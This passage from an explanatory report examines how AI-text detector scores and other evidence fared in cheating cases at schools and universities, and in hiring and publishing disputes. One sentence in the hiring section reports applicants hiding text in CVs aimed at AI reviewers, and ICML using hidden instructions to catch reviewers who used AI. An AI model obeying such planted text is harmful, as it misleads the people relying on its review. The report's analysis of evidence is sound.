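They argued that the school's handbook did not mention AI. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson replied that it banned "unauthorized use of technology" and plagiarism, and that nobody had authorised students to paste in AI text without attribution. RNH had also attended an English lesson where students were told to cite AI whenever they used it. He testified that he thought the lesson applied only to English. The judge did not believe him, partly because RNH had described the same instruction months earlier as "an academic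 honesty point".

The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but this made no difference because everyone agreed that RNH had used AI. Levenson refused to order a change to RNH's record before the case was decided, and found that the school's case was stronger on both the facts and the law.

### An expulsion without a detector score

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took in August 2024. He could use class materials but not AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that four faculty members graded the exam and suspected Yang had used AI. One of them entered the exam questions into an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's.

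Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him and both sides cross-examined witnesses. The panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. It pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing. It did not rely on detection software, although the file contained an AI-probability score, which Yang objected to.

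The graders' judgement is the weakest of these grounds. In the test by Isley and colleagues, experienced admissions officers agreed with a detector only somewhat more often than they would have by guessing. The similarity between Yang's exam and a chatbot's answers is also weak evidence, because two competent answers to the same question will share a lot of content. It would have been stronger evidence if the graders had also compared other students' exams with the chatbot's answers. An irrelevant source is better evidence, because the student can be asked why it is there.

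In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. It found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion and no breach of the university's procedures. Yang complained that he had received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court noted that he had known about the AI evidence for months. A federal court had dismissed a separate lawsuit in October 2025. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the dismissal was without prejudice, so Yang could file again, partly because he had not yet used all his remedies in Minnesota.

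Yang lost his student visa as well as his place because of the decision, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. A year before the exam, he had handed in homework containing an instruction to rewrite the text "like a foreign student write but no ai", TechSpot reported. He received a warning, and said he had used AI only to check his English.

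### The Munich application essay

*Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (VG München, 2024), a ruling by Munich's administrative court, contains the fullest reasoning about a detector score. The Technical University of Munich required applicants to its master's programme in management and technology to submit an essay in English and tick a box confirming that they had not used undeclared tools such as ChatGPT. The university excluded one applicant after a detector attributed 71% of their essay to AI.

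The university treated the score as a reason to look more closely. A professor and a colleague then reviewed the essay and found that its parts differed sharply in quality. The passages the software had marked were dense, logical and free of errors, while the others had clumsy phrases and slips such as "united Kingdom". The introduction announced only five of the essay's six topics, and the sixth was more loosely structured. The essay also spelled out abbreviations repeatedly, as if the text came from several separate prompts.

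The dates of the examples were the most telling detail. Passages about examples from 2023 were weak, but a passage about one from 2019 had the polish of AI text. The professor explained that chatbots at the time knew little about events after September 2021, so the applicant would have had to write about newer examples without their help.

The applicant objected that the reviewers had only compared marked passages with unmarked ones, and that a human check should work without the marks. The objection is strong because, if the software treats errors as a sign of human writing, the passages it marks will contain fewer errors whoever wrote them. The court held that the decision rested entirely on the human review, but much of that review started from the software's marks. The pattern in the dates is harder to dismiss than the difference in errors.

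The applicant had graduated in the top 1% of their year and earned the highest possible score on a standard writing test. The court replied that skill in English might explain why an essay was good, but not why it was uneven. It also noted that the applicant had not produced earlier versions of the file or records of their research. Another detector found nothing suspicious, but this did not help the applicant because the university's case did not depend on its own detector's score.

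The university told the court that 10–15% of essays had scored above 30% since it began using the software, and that reviewers had judged the score probably correct in nearly all of these cases. The reviewers knew the scores, so their agreement is not an independent check. Still, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and flags 10–15% of all essays, at most 7–10% of the flagged essays are human-written. If it wrongly flags 5% of human essays, that maximum rises to between a third and a half.

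The court rejected the urgent application in May 2024. It added that a human check would in any case be advisable under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The university said that people review every essay. But it wrote down its reasons in this case only after the court asked for them, so an applicant who had not sued might never have learned them.

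### Earlier work, later tests and translation errors

In an earlier Munich case, the university compared an applicant's essay with a much weaker one the applicant had submitted the year before (VG München, 2023). According to DFN's *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024), the court accepted that significant differences from an applicant's earlier work or from other applicants' essays could be prima facie evidence, and the software played only a minor part.

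A Hamburg teacher similarly compared a ninth-grader's reading log about an English book with a class test the pupil wrote on the same book 11 days later. The test had much weaker spelling and grammar, according to VG Hamburg (2025), and the log received the lowest grade. *ChatGPT in der Schule* reports that the court refused the pupil's urgent application and held that passing off AI text as one's own can be cheating even if the school's rules do not name the tool.

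A comparison like this is easy for the student to understand and challenge, but it can make legitimate help look like AI use. People write better at home with a dictionary than in a timed test, and they can improve a lot in a year. Newby's tutor could also have improved his essay.

Berlin's administrative court relied on errors in the text when it upheld a failing grade for a business student's bachelor's thesis, according to juspol's *KI in der Abschlussarbeit vor Gericht, zweiter Akt* (2026). A German source had used "Milliarden" (billions), but the thesis had "Billionen" (trillions). The court concluded that the figure had been translated into English and back. In another passage, the English verb "compromise" had become a German word with the wrong meaning. The student unsuccessfully cited software that rated the thesis as human-written.

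The Berlin court did not use prima facie evidence and had to be convinced itself, to a degree of certainty sufficient for practical life. juspol, which prepares German police students for exams, reports that the court thought only generative AI could explain the errors. But an ordinary translation program, or a person translating carelessly from an English source, could also turn billions into trillions. The errors therefore seem better evidence that the student did not work directly from the German source than that a chatbot wrote the thesis. The court also had evidence of plagiarism. juspol says it wrote its post with the help of AI, so the judgment itself would be a safer source for details.

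In February 2026, a court in Kassel upheld the University of Kassel's decisions to fail a bachelor's thesis in computer science and a term paper in a master's programme, and to bar both students from resitting. *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* (Brandstädter, 2026) wrongly attributes these penalties to the court. Hochschule Stralsund's *Einsatz von generativen KI-Systemen* (2026) cites the two rulings to students as confirmation that undeclared AI use can be serious deception.

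The company Acurio quotes the Kassel court as holding that work stops being independent "already with a single undeclared use of generative AI". If other courts follow this ruling, a student who used a chatbot for one paragraph without declaring it could in principle face the same finding as one who used it for the whole thesis. Universities would then need to state clearly which uses students must declare.

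### The 6,000 referrals at Australian Catholic University

Court cases are too few to show what happens to most accusations, but one Australian university's figures give some idea. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including every case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

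The figures do not support some accounts' description of all 6,000 students as falsely accused. If the figures are right, about 5,400 referrals concerned AI, and the university dismissed about 1,500 of all referrals. It could have dismissed anywhere from 17% to 28% of the AI cases, depending on how many of the other 600 cases it dismissed.

Even that range isn't the detector's error rate, because the university may have dismissed cases against some students who used AI and found others responsible who hadn't. Many referrals may also have started with an instructor's suspicion. Still, the university dismissed 1,500 cases, so many students went through an investigation that led to no finding against them.

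### Which evidence held up

| Case | Role of the detector | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi | Main evidence | Student's remark about Grammarly | Decision annulled |
| Hingham | Started the inquiry | Revision history, invented books, admission | School's penalties left in place |
| Minnesota | Panel did not rely on it | Graders' judgement, irrelevant sources, inconsistent testimony | Expulsion upheld |
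| Munich, 2024 | Prompted a review | Uneven quality, dates of examples | Urgent application refused |
| Berlin | Student cited a "human" result | Translation errors, plagiarism | Failing grade upheld |

Accusations that rested mainly on a detector score often failed. Adelphi lost in court, Australian Catholic University dropped its own accusations, and at Washington State University a third of the hearing boards' AI cases failed because the instructor had no other evidence. The institutions with other evidence won. But five court cases are too few to establish a rule, and Adelphi lost largely because of how it handled the case. Judges in all these places also tend to defer to academics' judgement, so institutions would probably win most cases anyway.

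Three students offered a second detector's result, but it helped only the one at Adelphi. The accusation there depended on a detector score, so an opposite score was relevant. The Munich and Berlin cases rested on features of the text, which the students needed to explain.

The other evidence varied in quality. A citation to a book that doesn't exist is close to conclusive evidence that something went wrong, although the student could have got the reference from a chatbot and written the text alone. A revision history can be strong evidence when the student can't explain it, as in Hingham, but many honest people write in one program and paste into another. Comparisons with earlier work are weaker unless the student wrote both pieces under similar conditions, and graders' confidence that they can recognise AI writing is weaker still.

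None of these cases included a proper oral check of whether the student understood the work. In Hingham, the conversation produced an admission. In Minnesota, the panel held inconsistent answers against Yang, but students may also contradict themselves because they are nervous or speak English as a second language. The Berlin student's degree required an oral examination on the thesis, but it never took place because the examiners had already failed the thesis for cheating.

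### Fairness to the accused and to everyone else

Newby's case supports Mount Royal University's objection that a score gives the accused nothing to check. He could answer the 100% score only with a denial and two more numbers. The Munich applicant lost, but received written reasons and could answer them one by one. Giving students specific reasons they can check before the decision would therefore help more than showing them their scores.

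Students who don't use AI are also harmed if nobody enforces the rules. Hingham's head of department found that RNH had gained an unfair advantage over classmates who had done the work themselves. The harm is more direct when applicants compete for limited places, because an applicant who submits an AI-written essay can take a place from someone who wrote their own. The Munich court compared using AI with having another person write the essay.

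These two arguments largely concern the same people, though they are often set against each other. The honest student who loses out to a classmate using a chatbot is also the one a false flag would harm. Enforcement helps that student only if it reliably catches others, and requiring solid evidence makes it less reliable. Invented books, pasted blocks and mistranslated numbers come from people who did not check their work. A student who verifies every reference and retypes the text leaves none of these traces, so hearings that require them will mostly punish careless students.

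## Employers: detectors in hiring and paid writing

Job applicants and freelance writers accused of using AI can rarely ask for a hearing, as students usually can, so mistakes about them leave few records. Employers also seldom publish their rules on detectors or say how often their checks go wrong, and many surveys come from companies that sell hiring software or CV tools. The best figures on recruitment are from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British membership body, but they cover only early-career jobs. For paid writing, the main sources are news reports about a few disputes over books in 2026.

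### Do recruiters run detectors?

There seems to be no reliable count of recruiters who run CVs or cover letters through a detector. The closest figure comes from Ulster University's 2025 survey of graduate employers, in which 64% had not considered using a detector, although half suspected that candidates were using AI. Some of the other 36% may have considered one and decided against it, so use was probably below 36%.

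Many employers have no reason to look for AI text because they allow it. According to ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), 46% of employers had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages. Another 29% advised against it but did nothing if candidates ignored the advice. Employers that allowed AI most often did so for CVs and cover letters. ISE reported in its summary of the year that only 10% had banned AI or introduced technical measures to prevent its use.

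Recruiters who dislike applications written with AI often rely on their own judgment to spot them. In figures from CV Genius, which sells CV tools, about 74% of hiring managers said they could tell when an applicant had used AI, and more than half were significantly less likely to hire someone who had (Fortune, 2025). Their confidence is probably misplaced, judging by Isley and colleagues' tests of admissions officers. Recruiters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they rarely find out whether a rejected applicant wrote the letter without AI.

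*Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 people in the UK and Ireland by Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software. In it, 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. This figure gives little indication of how many applicants were wrongly rejected, because an employer that rejected one counts the same as an employer that rejected hundreds.

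An employer that rejected everyone who had used AI could lose most of its applicants. In CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), 64% of 3,207 candidates said they had used AI to help with an application; a year earlier, just under half had said so. CharityJob is a job board for the charity sector, so the figure may not hold elsewhere, and "help" could mean anything from checking spelling to writing the whole letter.

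Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI to recruiters. The Careers & Enterprise Company, which works on careers education in England, finds that employers don't consistently tell candidates where they may use AI. It adds that poorer students may rely on free tools or avoid AI, while richer students can pay for better ones.

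### Interviews and online tests

Employers worry more about AI in interviews and tests than in cover letters. ISE (2026) found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. In the breakdown given by Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), 66% of employers had at least one candidate misuse AI in an interview, and 47% reported AI use in online assessments. Only 10% reported it in application questions, CVs or cover letters, probably because so many employers allow it there.

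These figures don't show how common cheating is. ISE says the survey covered 155 employers with more than 1.7 million applications between them. A large employer is therefore likely to meet at least one cheat even if cheating is rare. ISE also combines suspected and confirmed cases, and a nervous candidate can look suspicious without cheating.

Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told the press that he becomes suspicious in a video interview when a candidate pauses, says something like "That's a good question", and then gives an unnaturally formal answer. When the agency thinks a candidate is using AI, it usually ends the interview. Tech Times UK points out that people also pause and speak formally without AI. Someone interviewing in a second language may do both, and if the agency ends the interview, they have no chance to explain.

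There is little reliable public evidence on how coding-test platforms flag AI help, or how often they are wrong. The low error rates of the best detectors come mostly from tests on prose and may not apply to code. Competent programmers often solve a short exercise in nearly the same way, so similarity to a chatbot's answer is weak evidence, as it was in the Minnesota exam case. An employer could learn more by asking the candidate to explain the code or change it during a call.

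### How employers change selection

In ISE's 2025 survey, 33% of employers said they were redesigning their selection process because of generative AI, up from 23% a year earlier, and another 46% were reviewing theirs. But 30% had no approach for detecting or dealing with misconduct. Among employers that had one, the most common measures were guidelines on cheating and time limits on assessments. By 2026, 82% of employers gave candidates guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55%.

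In-person interviews and group exercises are harder to complete with hidden AI help, and employers still run them almost entirely with human assessors. In the Greenhouse survey, 90% of employers had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those (about 44% of all employers surveyed) had added another human interview. There seem to be no good figures on how many employers have dropped cover letters.

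Employers cannot interview everyone, though. ISE counted 141 applications per graduate job in 2026, so a 15-minute conversation with each applicant would take about 35 hours per vacancy. Greenhouse proposes having AI conduct the first interview, and 41% of employers in its survey already use AI interviews. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in that solution, and Morrow's experience suggests that some applicants will use AI too.

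Applicants also try to influence the software that reads their CVs. A quarter of employers in the Greenhouse survey reported finding hidden text in CVs aimed at AI reviewers. ICML also used hidden instructions, but to detect reviewers who used AI.

Anthropic first banned AI in job applications and later allowed it. *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn* (Burleigh, 2025) reported the change in July 2025 and dated the ban to May, but Fortune (2025) had reported the ban in February. Anthropic now encourages candidates to use Claude to improve their applications and prepare for interviews, but still wants to see their own thinking in assessments and interviews (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*). This policy resembles Curtin University's two-lane system, and it gives Anthropic little need to know whether AI worded a cover letter.

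### One scan and a withdrawn novel

Publishers care much more about who chose the words, because they are buying those words. In November 2026, the literary agent Sara O'Keefe was offering *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, to publishers in several countries. She then withdrew it. This is one of the better documented cases because a newsletter article, which Schmidt reposted, reprints her withdrawal letter.

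Before signing the author, O'Keefe had asked whether any AI was used in the work, and the author said no. The agency's contract also prohibited using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe then ran portions of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston, and both rated them as human-written.

One morning, O'Keefe learned that a British publisher was concerned about the novel because Pangram had indicated that it contained AI-generated text. The author showed O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. She said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but had not used a language model for her prose. O'Keefe dropped her the same day "out of an abundance of caution", suspended all deals and began to cancel those already agreed.

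Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that these included a two-book deal with the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy. Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool, so it has an interest in how people see detectors. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, O'Connor Mertens again denied using AI and pointed to her drafts, handwritten notes and research. Nobody has publicly established that she used it.

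The two "human" results don't help her much, because they covered only portions of the book and detectors often disagree. Grammar corrections are also unlikely to explain a strong Pangram result, since Pangram rarely flags light editing. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much of the novel Pangram flagged, which O'Keefe's letter omits. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one passage in 1,000 and a novel has 90 passages. If the errors were independent, about 9% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage. Chance alone almost certainly wouldn't flag half the book, but a detector that consistently misclassified the author's style could.

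### What the drafts could show

In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, the publishing analyst Friedman (2026) argues that drafts and notes do not clear an author of using AI. A writer who is stuck can give a chatbot all their notes and early chapters and have it fix the plot or finish the manuscript. Good notes make the chatbot more useful, so a writer who used AI heavily may have plenty of them. Friedman therefore advises writers not to create records they wouldn't normally keep.

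This is a good objection to counting drafts, but someone could also read them and trace each flagged passage back through the 11 versions. A passage that grew over several drafts, with false starts and small corrections, would support the author, while one that appeared complete in the ninth draft would need explaining. O'Keefe's letter doesn't describe such a comparison, and it would have been hard to finish in the few hours before she decided. NeurIPS at least invited some authors to submit a version history before it rejected their papers.

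Early files can also be used against an author. Les Éditions du Boréal, a publisher in Quebec, dropped Thélyson Orélien after his novel was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, a leading French literary prize. Friedman writes that Boréal had found evidence of AI use in early versions. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), the evidence was AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, and Boréal could not establish how the AI had contributed. Such markers may show that a file passed through an AI tool, but not whether the tool wrote a chapter or only corrected its punctuation.

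### Other books and freelance work

Even when a detector correctly flags a book, the result doesn't identify who added the AI text. Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026. Readers had complained about the prose for months, but Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that Hachette didn't act until shortly after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use. A test by Pangram's founder had suggested that AI generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. Ballard denied using AI and blamed an editor for the passages. Hachette asks authors to disclose AI use, Pajiba notes, but an author can't disclose an editor's use of AI without knowing about it.

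Writers can be accused of using AI even if their publisher hasn't run a detector. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that a doctoral student in Texas lost a contract after an editor accused him of writing parts of the book with AI. In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the story that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Avis (2026), in *The View From Base Camp*, relays the winner's denial and his fear that detectors will create a bias against writers telling their own stories. The organizers had not withdrawn the award at that point. Anyone can scan a published text, so writers can still be accused after an editor accepts their work.

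Publishers have no common approach to AI detection. Penguin Random House has said that it uses detection, and Friedman expects more agents and publishers to follow. *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) reports that Coach House Books in Toronto considers the tools unreliable and instead asks writers to be upfront about AI. The literary scout Farber, in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, wants agents to act together. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) reports that publishers have cancelled several books and that many authors fear being wrongly accused.

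Known cancellations are few compared with the number of books published each year. In September, Friedman argued in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* (2026) that the panic online bore little resemblance to what agencies and publishers were doing. The *Wild Horse Country* case came two months later, but one case doesn't show that she was wrong about the industry.

Freelancers are harder to study than novelists because few well-documented cases exist of one losing a client over a flag. Perhaps this is because a client can simply stop commissioning them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) describes an influx of AI-written pitches to magazines, which gives editors a good reason to screen. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that some writers who say editors falsely accused them are left wondering what triggered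 the result. That makes it hard for them to adapt their prose.

### Rejection without a hearing

An employer that turns down 140 of 141 applicants doesn't have to prove anything about them, unlike a university that wants to punish a student. It seldom gives detailed reasons, and the applicants usually have nobody to appeal to. A false flag also does the employer little harm when other good candidates are available, so the employer has less reason than a university to find out how often its detector is wrong.

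If many employers buy the same detector and it mistakes a person's style for AI writing, they may all reject that person without explanation. This is a realistic worry in publishing, because Friedman writes that agents and publishers largely use Pangram. The risk remains even though Pangram has one of the lowest measured error rates. In O'Connor Mertens's case, one publisher's scan was enough to end negotiations in several countries.

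The law gives applicants some protection, but how far it covers the use of AI-text detectors is uncertain. The EU's limits on fully automated decisions, which came up in the Munich essay case, also apply outside universities. They would matter most if software rejected applicants on a score with no human involved, and may offer much less protection if a recruiter saw the flag and then read the application. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has issued guidance on AI in recruitment, according to ITPro. There seems to be no published ruling on the use of an AI-text detector in hiring.

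Authors have contracts, which might give them more to argue about in court. But Friedman wrote in late November that nobody seemed to be bringing such cases. Most writers can't afford to sue, and they would have to hand over their files and messages to the other side. According to Entangled Text, O'Connor Mertens is taking legal advice. A lawsuit could reveal how much of her novel Pangram flagged, and which passages.
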